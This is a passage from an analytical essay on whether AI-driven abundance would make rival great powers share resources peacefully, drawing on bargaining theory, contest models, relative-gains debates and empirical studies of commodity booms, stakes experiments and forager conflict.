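| None ($a=0$) | 0.89 | 0.9999 | 0.999999999999 |
| Slight ($a=0.1$) | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Equal to all other wants ($a=1$) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nine times all other wants ($a=9$) | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Every version of A becomes more cautious as resources grow from 10 units to 10,000, but further growth to a trillion has no visible effect on the caution of the three versions that care about rank. If A values rank as much as everything else combined, more than a 75% chance of winning is enough for it to fight, however rich the universe is. If A were certain to beat B, a 25% risk that the fighting would destroy everything would deter it.

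Concern for rank weakens the case for restraint less than the weak linear want described earlier. The value of satisfying that want kept growing with total resources until it outweighed everything else, so abundance eventually made the actor more willing to fight. The value of rank has a ceiling because a share can never exceed one, so past a certain point more abundance only stops strengthening that case.

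If both powers have these values and even odds of winning, they also do better by dividing everything equally, which gives each $V+a/2$, than by fighting, which gives each an expected $(V+a)/2$. Each gains $V/2$ from peace however much it cares about rank, because a fight with even odds would not improve its expected rank. Uneven odds make an equal split harder to sustain. With $a=9$ and $V=1$, it suits both only while each side's chance of winning is between 45% and 55%. If A had an 80% chance, it would demand at least 78% of the total, and B would fight rather than give up more than 89%. The remaining bargaining range is narrow, and a bigger universe would not widen it.

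The model treats rank as a matter of degree. Suppose instead that A cares only whether it is first, not by how much, and values being first as much as everything else it wants combined. With 51% of the total, A already has all it wants and should never attack, but with 49% it should attack if it has more than an even chance of winning. The power to worry about under an unequal agreement may then be the one that came a close second, and swapping the two shares would give the other power the same grievance.

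### Many rankings and limits on the race

One reply is that rivals can compete in different contests. If A values science most and B values art most, each can rank first in the field it values most. Individuals seem to choose among rankings in roughly this way. When researchers asked mid-career Finns which income ranking they cared about most, nearly half chose the one within their own occupation, and few chose the national one.

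Great powers may have less choice about which status contests to enter, because they are few and each watches the others closely. A government that lost the race to Mars would find it hard to satisfy its citizens with success in a field like ceramics. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that zero-sum contests become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet their basic needs, and that rich societies may be less peaceful in the long run than many assume. It also finds some contests worse than others. A race to build the best telescope gives both powers better telescopes, but in a race to own the most asteroids, they claim the resources that restraint was supposed to leave unclaimed.

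Rivals can also agree to limit a status contest, since they may all be wasting resources on it. Frank compares such contests to arms races and often uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. An ice hockey player gains a slight edge by skating without a helmet, so all the players leave theirs off, and then no one has an edge and everyone is in more danger. The same players will vote for a rule requiring helmets. For ordinary consumers, Frank proposes a tax on spending, modelled on charges for pollution.

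If A and B each spend 5% of their output on prestige projects and then both double that spending, their ranking stays the same and each has another 5% of its output less to spend on other things. This loss gives them a reason to sign a treaty limiting such spending, but abundance weakens that reason because a power with more than it can use hardly misses the 5%. The weaker incentive does not matter much as long as the money goes on monuments.

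No authority above two sovereign powers can collect Frank's tax from them, and a limit they agree on instead can itself become a ranking. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States the same battleship tonnage and Japan three fifths of that. Many in the Japanese navy resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Status was not the only reason, since the ratio also affected Japan's security. Equal limits would avoid the insult, but a much stronger power may see no reason to accept them.

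In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that a vast increase in resources would somewhat soften the concern for status, because everyone could have a high standard of living even if some people remained far richer than others. Abundance makes coming last much less painful, but it does little for someone who already lives well and minds coming second. A great power is more likely to be in the second position.

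### Wanting more in order to be safe

A power that does not care about status at all may still watch its rival's gains, because wealth can pay for weapons. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that this is why states often turn down agreements that would benefit both sides. With no world government to protect them, they worry that a partner who gains more today could be a stronger enemy tomorrow. He expressed the idea in a formula. If A gains $g_A$ from a deal and B gains $g_B$, the deal is worth

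$$g_A-k\,(g_B-g_A)$$

to A, where $k$ measures how much A minds falling behind. Grieco thought $k$ was smaller between allies than between old adversaries, but always above zero.

Suppose a joint mining project would bring A 2 units and B 3. If $k$ is 5, the deal is worth 2 − 5(3 − 2) = −3 to A, and A refuses it. Making the project a thousand times larger does not help, since the gains would then be 2,000 and 3,000 and the deal would be worth −3,000 to A. A would accept if the gains were divided equally, or if B paid A enough to even them out. So Grieco's states can cooperate, but they need balanced gains.

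The political scientist Robert Powell (1991) replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that the formula treats concern about relative gains as a preference, when it arises from a state's circumstances. In his model, states care only about how much they themselves end up with. A gap in current gains worries them if the side that is ahead could later benefit from using force. If war would be too destructive for that side to benefit, the gap is harmless and the two can cooperate.

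Suppose, for example, that a deal leaves A with 40 units and B with 60, and the lead gives B an 80% chance of winning a war for the whole 100. If war destroys 10 units, B can expect 72 from fighting, which is more than the 60 it has, so A should refuse the deal. If war destroys 30 units, B can expect only 56 and has no reason to attack, so A can accept its smaller gain. With these odds, the deal is safe if war would destroy more than 25 units.

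Unlike Grieco's formula, Powell's reply leaves room for the argument from abundance. B in this example values every unit equally. If B instead had the bounded curve and would be left with one unit after a defeat, it would need a better than 99% chance of winning before it gave up its 60 units to fight for the 90 that would survive the war. Force would then not be worthwhile, even though war would destroy fairly little, and B's lead need not worry A. So when powers want more only for safety, abundance can remove their reason for wanting more, provided that each can tell the other is satiable. If they doubted this, the fear would return. Abundance does not remove the desire for status, because a power that enjoys being ahead enjoys it whether or not anyone could attack.

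Relative gains also matter less when there are more powers. Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains block cooperation mainly when there are only two states and both care far more about their relative position than about their absolute gains. If a third power, C, gains nothing from the mining project and A compares itself with the average of its rivals, A still gains 2, while its rivals gain 1.5 on average. With $k=5$, the deal is now worth 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 to A. A falls behind B but pulls ahead of C, and if A refused, B might make the deal with C.

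This is less comforting if only two powers have advanced AI. A would have little reason to compare itself with countries that could never threaten it, so the contest would be close to the two-state case that Snidal treated as the exception. Adding more powers also doesn't help with status the way it helps with safety. In the model with a rank term, five equal powers could each count on only a fifth of the total. With $a$ and $V$ both equal to 1, the break-even chance would be 0.60 instead of 0.75, though each power would also find it harder to beat all the others.

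### Whether the weaker side can be safe

If a poorer power could defend itself reliably, neither side would need to match the other's gains. Drexler says this is possible: "resources held by one actor need not threaten the security of another." He calls the conclusion central to his whole argument and says it needs further investigation, but *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* does not argue for it.

A small power can be safe beside a much larger one only if attack costs much more than defence. Suppose an attacker must spend $r$ times as much as the defender to break through. A power with a tenth of all resources faces a rival with nine times as much, so it is safe only if $r$ is greater than nine. If the rival also grows faster, the ratio of their resources will eventually exceed any fixed $r$.

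Great distances would help the weaker side if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that settled star systems favour the defender. But rival powers will start on the same planet, and a power that loses there will have no distant stars to retreat to. The weaker side would need its defences ready before the stronger side could strike, during the years when the stronger side's lead may be growing fastest.

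Nuclear weapons currently provide security that does not depend on equal wealth. A country with a few dozen warheads that would survive an attack can deter a much richer enemy from trying to conquer it. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could remove this security by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile shield that nothing gets through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect spying to keep any technological lead short. But the fear may be dangerous even if it is mistaken, because a government that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may be quick to launch its weapons in a crisis.

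Each side would also have to see that the other's forces were defensive. Inspectors would find it difficult to count AI as they count missiles, and much of the equipment for settling space could serve as a weapon. A fleet that moves asteroids to a factory might also be able to move one towards a city. The powers might have to inspect each other's machines closely or limit what could operate near Earth. A richer power may object to giving up useful equipment so that a poorer one can feel safe.

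Secure defence would not remove the desire for power over others, which Drexler himself calls problematic. A power that wants safety would welcome a world in which nobody could conquer anyone, but one that wants to command its neighbours would see that world as a defeat and have good reason to act before their defences were finished.

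## How a larger prize affects the incentive to fight

The break-even calculation treats a power's odds of winning as fixed, but a power can improve them by spending more on weapons. Economic growth changes both the cost of that spending and the gains from victory.

Suppose a farmer earns $2 a day and an armed gang offers him $3. If a good harvest raises his earnings to $5, he stays on the farm. Economists call this the opportunity-cost effect, in which people fight less when they would have to give up more income to do it. If a company then strikes oil nearby, the gang expects to extort some of the revenue and raises its offer to $8. This is the rapacity effect, in which more wealth to seize makes fighting pay better.

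A boom can both discourage and encourage war. A government whose economy has grown loses more in a war that interrupts trade, but its rival's economy has probably grown too and is worth more to capture.

### The two-player contest

The standard model of such a fight comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. A and B compete for a prize worth $v$ to each of them. A hires $x$ soldiers and B hires $y$, at a cost of $w$ each. A's chance of winning is its share of all the soldiers, so its expected gain is

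$$v\,\frac{x}{x+y}-wx.$$

A should keep hiring until one more soldier costs exactly as much as he adds to its expected winnings, which happens when $vy/(x+y)^2=w$. B does the same calculation. Since they value the prize equally, they hire equal numbers, and setting $y=x$ gives

$$x=\frac{v}{4w}.$$

Each side therefore spends $wx=v/4$, a quarter of the prize's value. Together they spend half its value, so each expects a net gain of only $v/4$, compared with $v/2$ from an equal split without a fight.

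In the formula, the armies double if the value of the prize doubles, but if soldiers could earn twice as much in other jobs, $w$ doubles and the armies halve. If growth doubles both the value of the prize and $w$, the armies stay the same size, although each costs twice as much.

But $v$ is the value of the prize to the two powers, which may grow much more slowly than the prize itself. Suppose A and B would each give up 100 units of what they have today to get a prize of 100 units. The table shows what each would spend on a contest for that prize, and for one a thousand times larger, under each of the four utility functions used earlier.

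| How value grows with quantity | Spending for 100 units | Spending for 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25 | 25,000 |
| Square root | 25 | 791 |
| Logarithmic | 25 | 62.5 |
| Bounded | 25 | 25.3 |

Two powers with bounded utility, and so with satiable values, spend only 1% more fighting for the larger prize than for the smaller one. Two powers with linear utility would like to spend a thousand times as much, but their current resources may limit them. If each owns only 50 units today, it commits all of them once the prize reaches 200 units, and further growth in the prize cannot make the fight any bigger.

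Each power fights for the difference between winning and losing. If the winner of 100,000 units leaves the loser 1,000, the linear powers still spend 24,500 each, but the bounded ones spend only 0.025. In the earlier arithmetic, an attacker risked its guaranteed share, so a merciful winner made the gamble more tempting. In the contest, no power has a guaranteed share to risk, so mercy only reduces the difference between winning and losing.

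The powers may also value the prize differently. If it is worth 100 to A and 25 to B, A spends 16, B spends 4, and A wins four times out of five. A satiable power will therefore lose most contests for distant stars to a rival that wants them more, but it may not mind losing them. It will fight much harder if the prize includes what it already has.

The model assumes that a contest takes place, so it measures how hard the powers would fight, not whether they would. If two linear powers could make a deal that held, both would prefer to fighting any division that gave each of them more than a quarter of the prize. This bargaining range runs from 25–75 to 75–25 whatever the size of the prize, so a larger prize only increases what they waste if they fail to agree.

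### Booms that favour workers and booms that favour owners

In a real economy, the value of the loot and the wages of potential fighters rise and fall together. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, worked out which changes more. Their model has two industries, one that relies mainly on capital, such as oil, and one that relies mainly on labour, such as coffee. A third activity, appropriation, uses only labour and covers everything from stealing car stereos to guerrilla war. Workers choose whichever activity pays them most.

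Let $K$ be the amount of capital, $r$ the income from each unit of it, $L$ the number of workers and $w$ the wage. If $L_A$ people live by appropriation, they take a fraction $A(L_A)$ of everything the economy produces. Their number settles where

$$\frac{A(L_A)}{L_A}=\frac{1}{(r/w)K+L}.$$

The left-hand side is the fraction each appropriator takes, and it falls as more people join in. The equation depends on the ratio of capital income to wages, not on total wealth, so nobody would change occupation if $r$ and $w$ both grew a thousandfold. A coffee boom raises wages relative to capital income and draws people out of appropriation. An oil boom does the opposite, because the expanding oil industry hires fewer workers than the shrinking coffee industry lays off.

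A productivity gain can make an economy poorer by drawing people into appropriation. In one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples, 10 of every 100 people live by appropriation at the start. If the capital-intensive industry becomes 5% more productive, the number rises to about 15, but total output still increases. If it becomes 10% more productive, the number rises to 26 and total output falls slightly below its starting level.

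They also found that an oil boom can raise both wages and conflict in a version of the model where capital cannot move between industries, because the wealth available to steal grows faster than wages.

A subsidy for people in productive jobs reduces appropriation because anyone who leaves to join a gang loses it. The $40,000 a year that Bostrom and colleagues imagined for everyone would be a lump sum, which doesn't have this effect because people keep it whatever they do. It might relieve misery and resentment, which aren't in the model, but it would reduce this incentive to fight only if fighters stopped receiving it.

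AI-driven wealth would probably be more like oil than coffee. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a robot pays for itself in under six months. Once robots are that cheap, employers don't have to pay people much for the same work, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the robots. Wages might still rise for a while in jobs that machines can't do.

However, the oil result holds only if appropriation uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole. That is true of gangs and guerrillas today, but robots can be soldiers as well as workers. If armies become more automated than the rest of the economy, the result reverses and a boom in capital income makes fighting less attractive. If machines do all the work and all the fighting, wages no longer affect the incentive to fight. The model is therefore a reason to expect more violence inside a country where machines do most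 of the work and the rebels are still human, but it gives little reason to expect either war or peace between two governments with robot armies.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

These ideas are hard to test because violence also changes economies. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, conflict takes workers away from production, which shrinks the coffee industry and enlarges the oil industry. Violence may therefore cause a country to depend on oil.

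*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) dealt with this problem by using changes in world prices, which fighting in a particular Colombian town does little to affect. Coffee and oil were Colombia's two largest exports, and the country was in the middle of a civil war. When the price of coffee fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in the municipalities that grew more coffee. When the price of oil rose, both local government revenue and violence increased more in the oil region. These results are consistent with the opportunity-cost effect for coffee and the rapacity effect for oil. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern in six other agricultural and natural-resource sectors.

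Later research supports the coffee result more consistently than the oil result. Comparisons across countries link falling prices for farm, forest and fishery products to outbreaks of civil war, but find no statistically significant effect for minerals, metals, oil and gas. Economists disagree about whether commodity prices as a whole affect conflict at the country level. Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin (2021) pooled 46 natural experiments and found that commodity prices had no effect on conflict on average. When they separated the commodities, they found that higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it.

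We would expect an average of zero if the two effects are real and roughly cancel out. This average also makes it hard to argue that wealth calms or provokes people without asking who receives the wealth and who could steal it. But these studies concern civil wars in fairly poor countries, where young men could choose between picking coffee and fighting.

### Oil near a border

Wars between states are a closer comparison. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, measured how far oilfields lie from the borders between pairs of countries. Their theory predicts that conflict is more likely if at least one of the two has oil, and more likely still if the oil is close to the border. If both have oil, it predicts a higher risk of conflict when one country's fields are closer to the border than the other's.

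An oilfield's distance from the border affects the incentive to fight because a war often moves a border by only a short distance. If country A's oilfield is ten miles from the border, country B could capture it with a small advance, but if it is 500 miles away, B would have to conquer much of A. When both countries have oilfields ten miles from the border, each could lose as much from a small shift as it could gain.

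*Asymmetric oil*, by Caselli and his co-authors, estimates that when one country has oil near its border with a neighbour that has none, conflict between them is three to four times as likely as when neither has oil. Wars between states are rare, so the estimate rests on few of them. Countries have also fought over where to draw borders because of the oil, which makes cause and effect harder to separate than in the Colombian study.

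For A and B, this implies that the total amount of wealth may matter less than how easily one side could take the other's share. Two powers with equal shares of the asteroid belt might stay at peace despite its enormous wealth, but they could go to war over a single valuable site that one held and the other could easily reach.

### Large stakes in experiments

Experiments can show whether people accept a small share more readily when the total is large. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Responders commonly reject offers below 20% or 30% of the total, giving up money to punish a proposer they think is unfair. A weaker power that wrecked a lopsided deal out of anger would be acting in much the same way.

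Most of these experiments use small sums. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) raised the stakes a thousandfold, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, by running the game in poor villages in Northeast India. Their study had 458 participants from eight villages, and the top stake was worth about 1,600 hours' pay (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016, *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*). Because proposers rarely make very low offers, the instructions explained to them why a responder who cared only about money would accept even a tiny one.

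In one treatment, responders rejected 46% of offers when the stake was 20 rupees, 36% at 200, 20% at 2,000 and none at 20,000. Rejections fell even though proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. The offers were still larger in rupees, which seems to have mattered more. Even a tenth of the top stake was worth about 160 hours' pay.

*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary, reports only 24 games at the highest stake, with one rejection. Even if the true rejection rate were as high as 10%, an experiment of that size would produce at most one rejection about 29% of the time.

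Other experiments give mixed results. In Slovakia, where the largest stake was worth 62.5 hours' wages, responders rejected 26% of offers below half at the lowest stake and 14% at the highest. But in Indonesia, where the stakes reached three times a participant's monthly spending, *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1995) found that responders were about as willing to reject a given percentage at high stakes as at low ones, and that proposers were slightly more generous at high stakes. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies of these two games and found almost no effect of stakes on ultimatum offers. It measured only offers, so it does not contradict the Indian result about rejections.

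Poker players face a choice more like A's. Near the end of an online tournament, the remaining players can agree to divide the prize money or keep playing for it. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a study of 1,246 tournaments with an average prize pool of about $80,000. Players reached a deal in 31% of them, and in another 34% someone proposed a deal but the players didn't reach one. The size of the pool had only a very small effect on these decisions, and no significant effect among tournaments worth less than $100,000. If large sums made sharing much more attractive than gambling, larger pools should have led to noticeably more deals, although people who enter poker tournaments presumably like to gamble.

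Large stakes may also make people less trusting. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who can keep it or return some. *Does stake size matter in trust games* reports that players in rural Bangladesh sent a smaller proportion when the stakes were higher, though most still sent a substantial part. So a power may be happy with a tenth of the galaxy but doubt that its rival will hand over that share.

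The ultimatum results also apply poorly to great powers because the villagers were poor, and rejecting a low offer meant losing money they badly needed. A satiable power that already has most of what it wants gives up little by rejecting an insulting offer. Economists who treat fairness as a normal good, something people choose more of as they get richer, would expect such a power to reject insulting offers more often. Abundance might therefore make powers more willing to accept low offers while they still need their shares, and less willing later.

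### Foragers at rich sites

Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether abundance made foraging peoples more warlike. On the northwest coast of North America, salmon fed large villages that did no farming. The Tlingit, the Haida and their neighbours had hereditary nobles, treated good fishing sites as property and raided one another for slaves. Foragers in poorer places, such as the Kalahari Desert, mostly lived in small groups with few possessions and no powerful chiefs.

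Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith (1978) explained differences of this kind by arguing that people defend land when its food is dense and predictable enough to justify the effort. People would guard a salmon stream but not a few scattered desert plants. On this view, the northwest coast was dangerous because its wealth was concentrated in places that one group could hold and another could take.

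Other evidence links violence to scarcity. Mark Allen and colleagues (2016) studied thousands of burials from central California and found wounds from arrows and blades more often where the land produced less food. The land's productivity explained these wounds better than differences in political complexity did. Carol and Melvin Ember (1992) compared 186 mostly preindustrial societies and found more war among those with a history of unpredictable natural disasters. They suggested that people fought partly because they feared losing their food in the future.

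These findings are compatible, because hungry people may attack neighbours who hold a good site. None of them establishes cause. An arrow wound in a skeleton does not show whether the person was raiding or defending, and societies differ in many ways besides their food supply.

If fear of future shortage is the main cause of fighting, abundance would help only when the powers expected it to last. The location of resources matters more if the main cause is concentrated wealth. Rivals would have less reason to fight over most asteroids, which are scattered and have plenty of substitutes nearly as good, than over the Moon's poles, where ice lies close to a few places with almost constant sunlight.

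### Great powers and unclaimed resources

A Colombian farmer might choose between fighting and working, whereas a government that goes to war gives up whatever the war destroys or interrupts. A richer economy therefore restrains a government only if war would put that economy at risk. Two powers that depend on each other's factories would lose a great deal by fighting each other. If each had robot industries spread across the Solar System that would keep running during a war, growth would add much less to what they would lose.

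Timing also weakens the opportunity-cost effect. A power can see the prize years before it becomes rich, and until then it has only its present wealth to lose. Suppose two linear powers in the contest model learn today that the prize will be worth a thousand times what they thought, while the cost of a soldier stays the same. Each now wants an army a thousand times larger and will build as much of it as it can afford. If wages later rise a thousandfold too, the armies they want will shrink back to their original size, but by then the powers may already have fought.

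Foresight affects powers differently depending on what they want, which complicates Drexler's hope that they will cooperate if they understand the coming expansion in advance. It should make satiable powers more cooperative, because they learn that a share will be enough. For linear powers, which value each additional unit of resources equally, it raises the value of winning before it raises what they have to lose. Powers of either kind would react less if they cared little about the distant future.

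Unowned resources are also easier to take. B has to invade A and fight its soldiers to get A's oil, but B can land on an empty asteroid without attacking anyone. In the contest model, rockets and mining machines then replace soldiers, and each side's chance of winning depends on how many it launches. A larger prize leads both sides to spend more on this race, which may never turn into a war but would still mean that they weren't restraining themselves.

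Unclaimed resources such as asteroids have an advantage over oilfields already in production, because a state can give up its share without losing revenue that its citizens depend on. Two powers could agree to divide the asteroids before either had anything there to defend, as states have sometimes done with newly reachable land. The oil-border evidence suggests that they should do so while their ability to reach the asteroids is still similar. Once only one of them can launch on a large scale, it has little to fear from a race and much less reason to share.

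## Disagreement over the size and division of future resources

Two powers may both prefer sharing to fighting and still fail to agree on the shares. They may also disagree about how much there will be to share, since the growth that the argument from abundance relies on has not happened yet. States have long had similar trouble dividing provinces and trade, and political scientists have explained fairly precisely how states can fail to reach a deal that would suit them all.

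### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

War takes lives and money whoever wins, so both sides would do better to agree on the outcome in advance without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) calls their frequent failure to do so the central puzzle about war. Many familiar explanations don't solve it. For example, the lack of a world government to stop wars does not explain why two governments that can both foresee these losses fail to find a settlement they both prefer.

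Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. Both prefer any division that gives each more than $30 to fighting, so the bargaining range runs from 30–70 to 70–30. In general, if A would win with probability $p$, and a war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ as fractions of the prize, A's share can be anywhere between $p-c_A$ and $p+c_B$.

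Risk aversion widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon notes that two risk-averse powers have such divisions available even if war costs nothing. In Moorhouse's model of the United States and China, for example, the contest destroys nothing, yet at even odds both sides prefer any split between 1–99 and 99–1 to the contest.

Rivals also have to be able to divide what they are competing for, which is easier with asteroids and stars than with a throne. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain. The candidates could in principle have taken turns, but Fearon points out that this would have broken too many conventions to be workable. He thinks few disputes are indivisible by nature, because states can add money or concessions on other matters.

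A deal can fail for lack of trust even when both sides know which divisions both would prefer to war. If whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning the $100, each side can expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no division gives both that much. Two powers with logarithmic utility and 10,000 units at stake are less exposed to this problem, because an even split would hold unless striking first gave a side more than a 92.5% chance of winning.

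### When both sides expect to win

If A and B are each certain of victory in the $100 example, each values the fight at $80, so together they want $160. Their optimism is mutual, meaning that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. Slight mutual optimism does not prevent agreement here, because an even split remains acceptable until each side puts its own chance above 70%.

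Moorhouse's model assumes that the two powers agree on each side's chance of winning. Without that assumption, the table shows how highly each side can rate its own chance while both still accept an even split. As before, the loser keeps one unit and the contest destroys nothing.

| Utility function | Total of 100 | Total of 10,000 | Total of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49.5% | 50% | 50% |
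| Square root | 67.5% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| Logarithmic | 84.9% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Bounded | 99.0% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

Abundance helps the logarithmic and bounded powers reach a deal. Two logarithmic powers dividing 10,000 units would still share them evenly if each thought it had a 90% chance of winning. With a trillion units, they would do so even if each put its chance at 97%. If A put its chance at 95% and B put its own at 80%, A would insist on at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units and B on at least 1,585, so they could still agree on an uneven split.

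If rival powers value resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much to them, an even split fails once each puts its own chance of winning a war above about 50%. Only the destruction a war would cause raises that limit, to 62.5% if it would destroy a fifth of all resources.

Rivals can disagree about their chances in a war because nationalism makes leaders overconfident, or because wars are so complicated that experts reach different conclusions. Fearon argues that fully rational rivals with the same information should agree on the odds, so they can disagree only if at least one of them has private information, meaning relevant facts that the other side lacks. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chance at one half. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the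 region and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not correct the Russian estimate by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

Rivals in AI would face the same difficulty. A government that has made a secret breakthrough may hide it to avoid alarming the other side, and one that has not may hint that it has in order to win a larger share. Fearon shows that in such a situation, statements that a weak state can make as easily as a strong one carry no information. If A gave up more whenever B claimed to be strong, B would always claim to be strong. Acts that use resources or carry risk, such as building weapons or mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they can bring on the war they were supposed to prevent. In space, B could most convincingly prove that it can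 settle faster than A by starting to settle, which restraint rules out.

War can also break out when rivals agree on the odds but one is unsure what the other would accept. A wide bargaining range increases this risk by tempting the side that makes the offer to demand more. Suppose both know that the odds are even, and A can make B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A thinks it 90% likely that B is logarithmic and would settle for a little over 1% of the 10,000 units, and 10% likely that B is linear and would fight if offered less than about half. If A offers half, it keeps 5,000 units safely. If it demands nearly 99%, it has a 90% chance of getting about 9,900 units and a 10% chance of war. That gamble is worth about 6,250 units to a logarithmic A, so even a rather cautious power would risk war by making the larger demand.

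None of this lets anyone predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis led to war and another did not is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If so, a wider bargaining range can make war less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Haggling over a permanent settlement

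If Moorhouse's two powers have even odds of winning, each would accept as little as 1% of the total, and each knows that the other would too. They can therefore still disagree over how to divide the remaining 98%.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models an argument of this kind as a contest of patience. Two states can sign either of two deals. The one that A prefers gives A a share $x$ of the benefits, and the one that B prefers gives A only $y$. Each holds out until one of them gives in, and meanwhile they pay $c_1$ and $c_2$ a year for having no deal, where 1 is the value of a year's worth of the whole prize. If they discount the future at a rate $r$ a year and don't settle at once, the average wait is

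$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}.$$

Suppose the possible deals would give A either 90% or 10%, and each side loses 0.5 a year until they agree. They can expect to argue for nearly seven years if the discount rate is 10%, and for 67 years if it is 1%. If the choice were instead between 55% and 45%, they could expect to argue for about six months at the 10% rate.

Patient states hold out longer for better terms because they place more value on enjoying those terms for as long as the deal lasts. This runs against a common view in international relations that states that care about the future cooperate more easily. Fearon agrees that patient states have more reason to keep an agreement, since by cheating they would lose many years of cooperation, but he thinks they also have more reason to delay signing one. A permanent division of the galaxy between powers that barely discount the future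 would be about the hardest deal to reach. Temporary deals are easier. For example, central banks that need to support a currency for a few weeks have little to gain from holding out.

The model's limit of two possible deals matters because standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement when the sides can propose any split and have no secrets. When they do have secrets, some models predict long delays and others don't, and Fearon says that theory can't settle the question. The case studies he cites suggest that governments have more trouble agreeing on terms than he would expect if cheating were the main obstacle. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for instance, found little evidence that fear of broken promises hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But governments rarely negotiate seriously where they expect cheating, so a study of serious negotiations will tend to miss that problem.

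A deadlock harms restraint only if the powers prepare to fight while it lasts. If A and B leave the stars alone while they argue, they lose very little by the delay, and they keep waiting because they have not agreed. If they go on building rockets and weapons, one of them will probably pull ahead and then want different terms.

Very lopsided deals also break more easily. Fearon finds that when two states would suffer equally without a deal, an even split is the easiest to enforce, because the side with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. A weaker state will keep to worse terms because it has more to lose if cooperation ends. So although both of Moorhouse's powers would sign a 2–98 split at even odds, they would be unwise to rely on it.

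### Rival principles of division

A simple rule can shorten the bargaining by giving both sides an obvious place to settle, which game theorists call a focal point. But there are several simple rules, and each favours somebody. The table applies four of them to a split between the United States and China, using rough recent figures for population and output.

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
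| Equal shares per person | 19% | 81% |
| Equal shares per state | 50% | 50% |
| By output at market exchange rates | 60% | 40% |
| By output adjusted for local prices | 43% | 57% |

Two powers with logarithmic utility and equal chances of winning a race would prefer any of these splits to racing. But the best rule for the United States gives it three times as much as the worst, and a government can sincerely believe in whichever rule suits it.

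Equal shares per person appeal to anyone who thinks all human beings have the same claim on the stars. China and India would each get a little under a fifth, and the United States about 4%. The powers would have to set a date for counting populations. Otherwise a state could increase its share by increasing its population, which might be very easy if the law came to treat software minds as people. Equal shares per state would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, as much as China, and would reward countries for splitting up.

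Dividing future resources according to present power gives the strong the least reason to attack, because they already receive roughly what they could take. But it also rewards whoever arms fastest before power is measured, and it does not resolve disputes between rivals who disagree about who would win a war.

Under a rule based on contribution, American companies could claim a large share for building the leading AI systems. Taiwan could reply that it makes the chips, and people everywhere that they wrote the text the systems were trained on. There is no accepted way to weigh these claims. A rule based on risk would compensate people for the danger they faced. If a race to superintelligence might kill everyone, a farmer in Kenya bears as much of that danger as an engineer in California and had no say in it, so this rule leads back towards equal shares per person.

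The method of allocating resources can determine how they are divided, even if nobody states a principle for dividing them. Forethought considers auctions, in which someone with twice as much money can buy twice as many stars, so shares would depend on current wealth. A government could also give every citizen an equal number of tradeable "star credits", or it could prohibit ownership of stars and manage them collectively. Auctioning stars is less fanciful than it sounds. People treated the first serious proposal to auction the radio spectrum as a joke, but the first such auction in the United States raised more than $600 million.

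Bostrom and colleagues don't choose between rival views of who should get what, but look for policy changes that people with very different views would each have reason to want if superintelligence were coming. Powers could try something similar by mixing the rules. For example, they could divide half of everything per person and half by output at market rates, which would give the United States about 40%. They would then have to agree on the mixture. Abundance makes any of these outcomes tolerable to a power with satiable values, but gives the powers no basis for choosing among them.

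### When one side expects ordinary growth

All of these divisions depend on both sides expecting an enormous total. Suppose instead that B holds 40 of today's 100 units and expects the world economy to grow by half over the next 20 years. A offers B a guaranteed 20% of everything. B expects to have 60 units without the deal and 30 with it, so it refuses.

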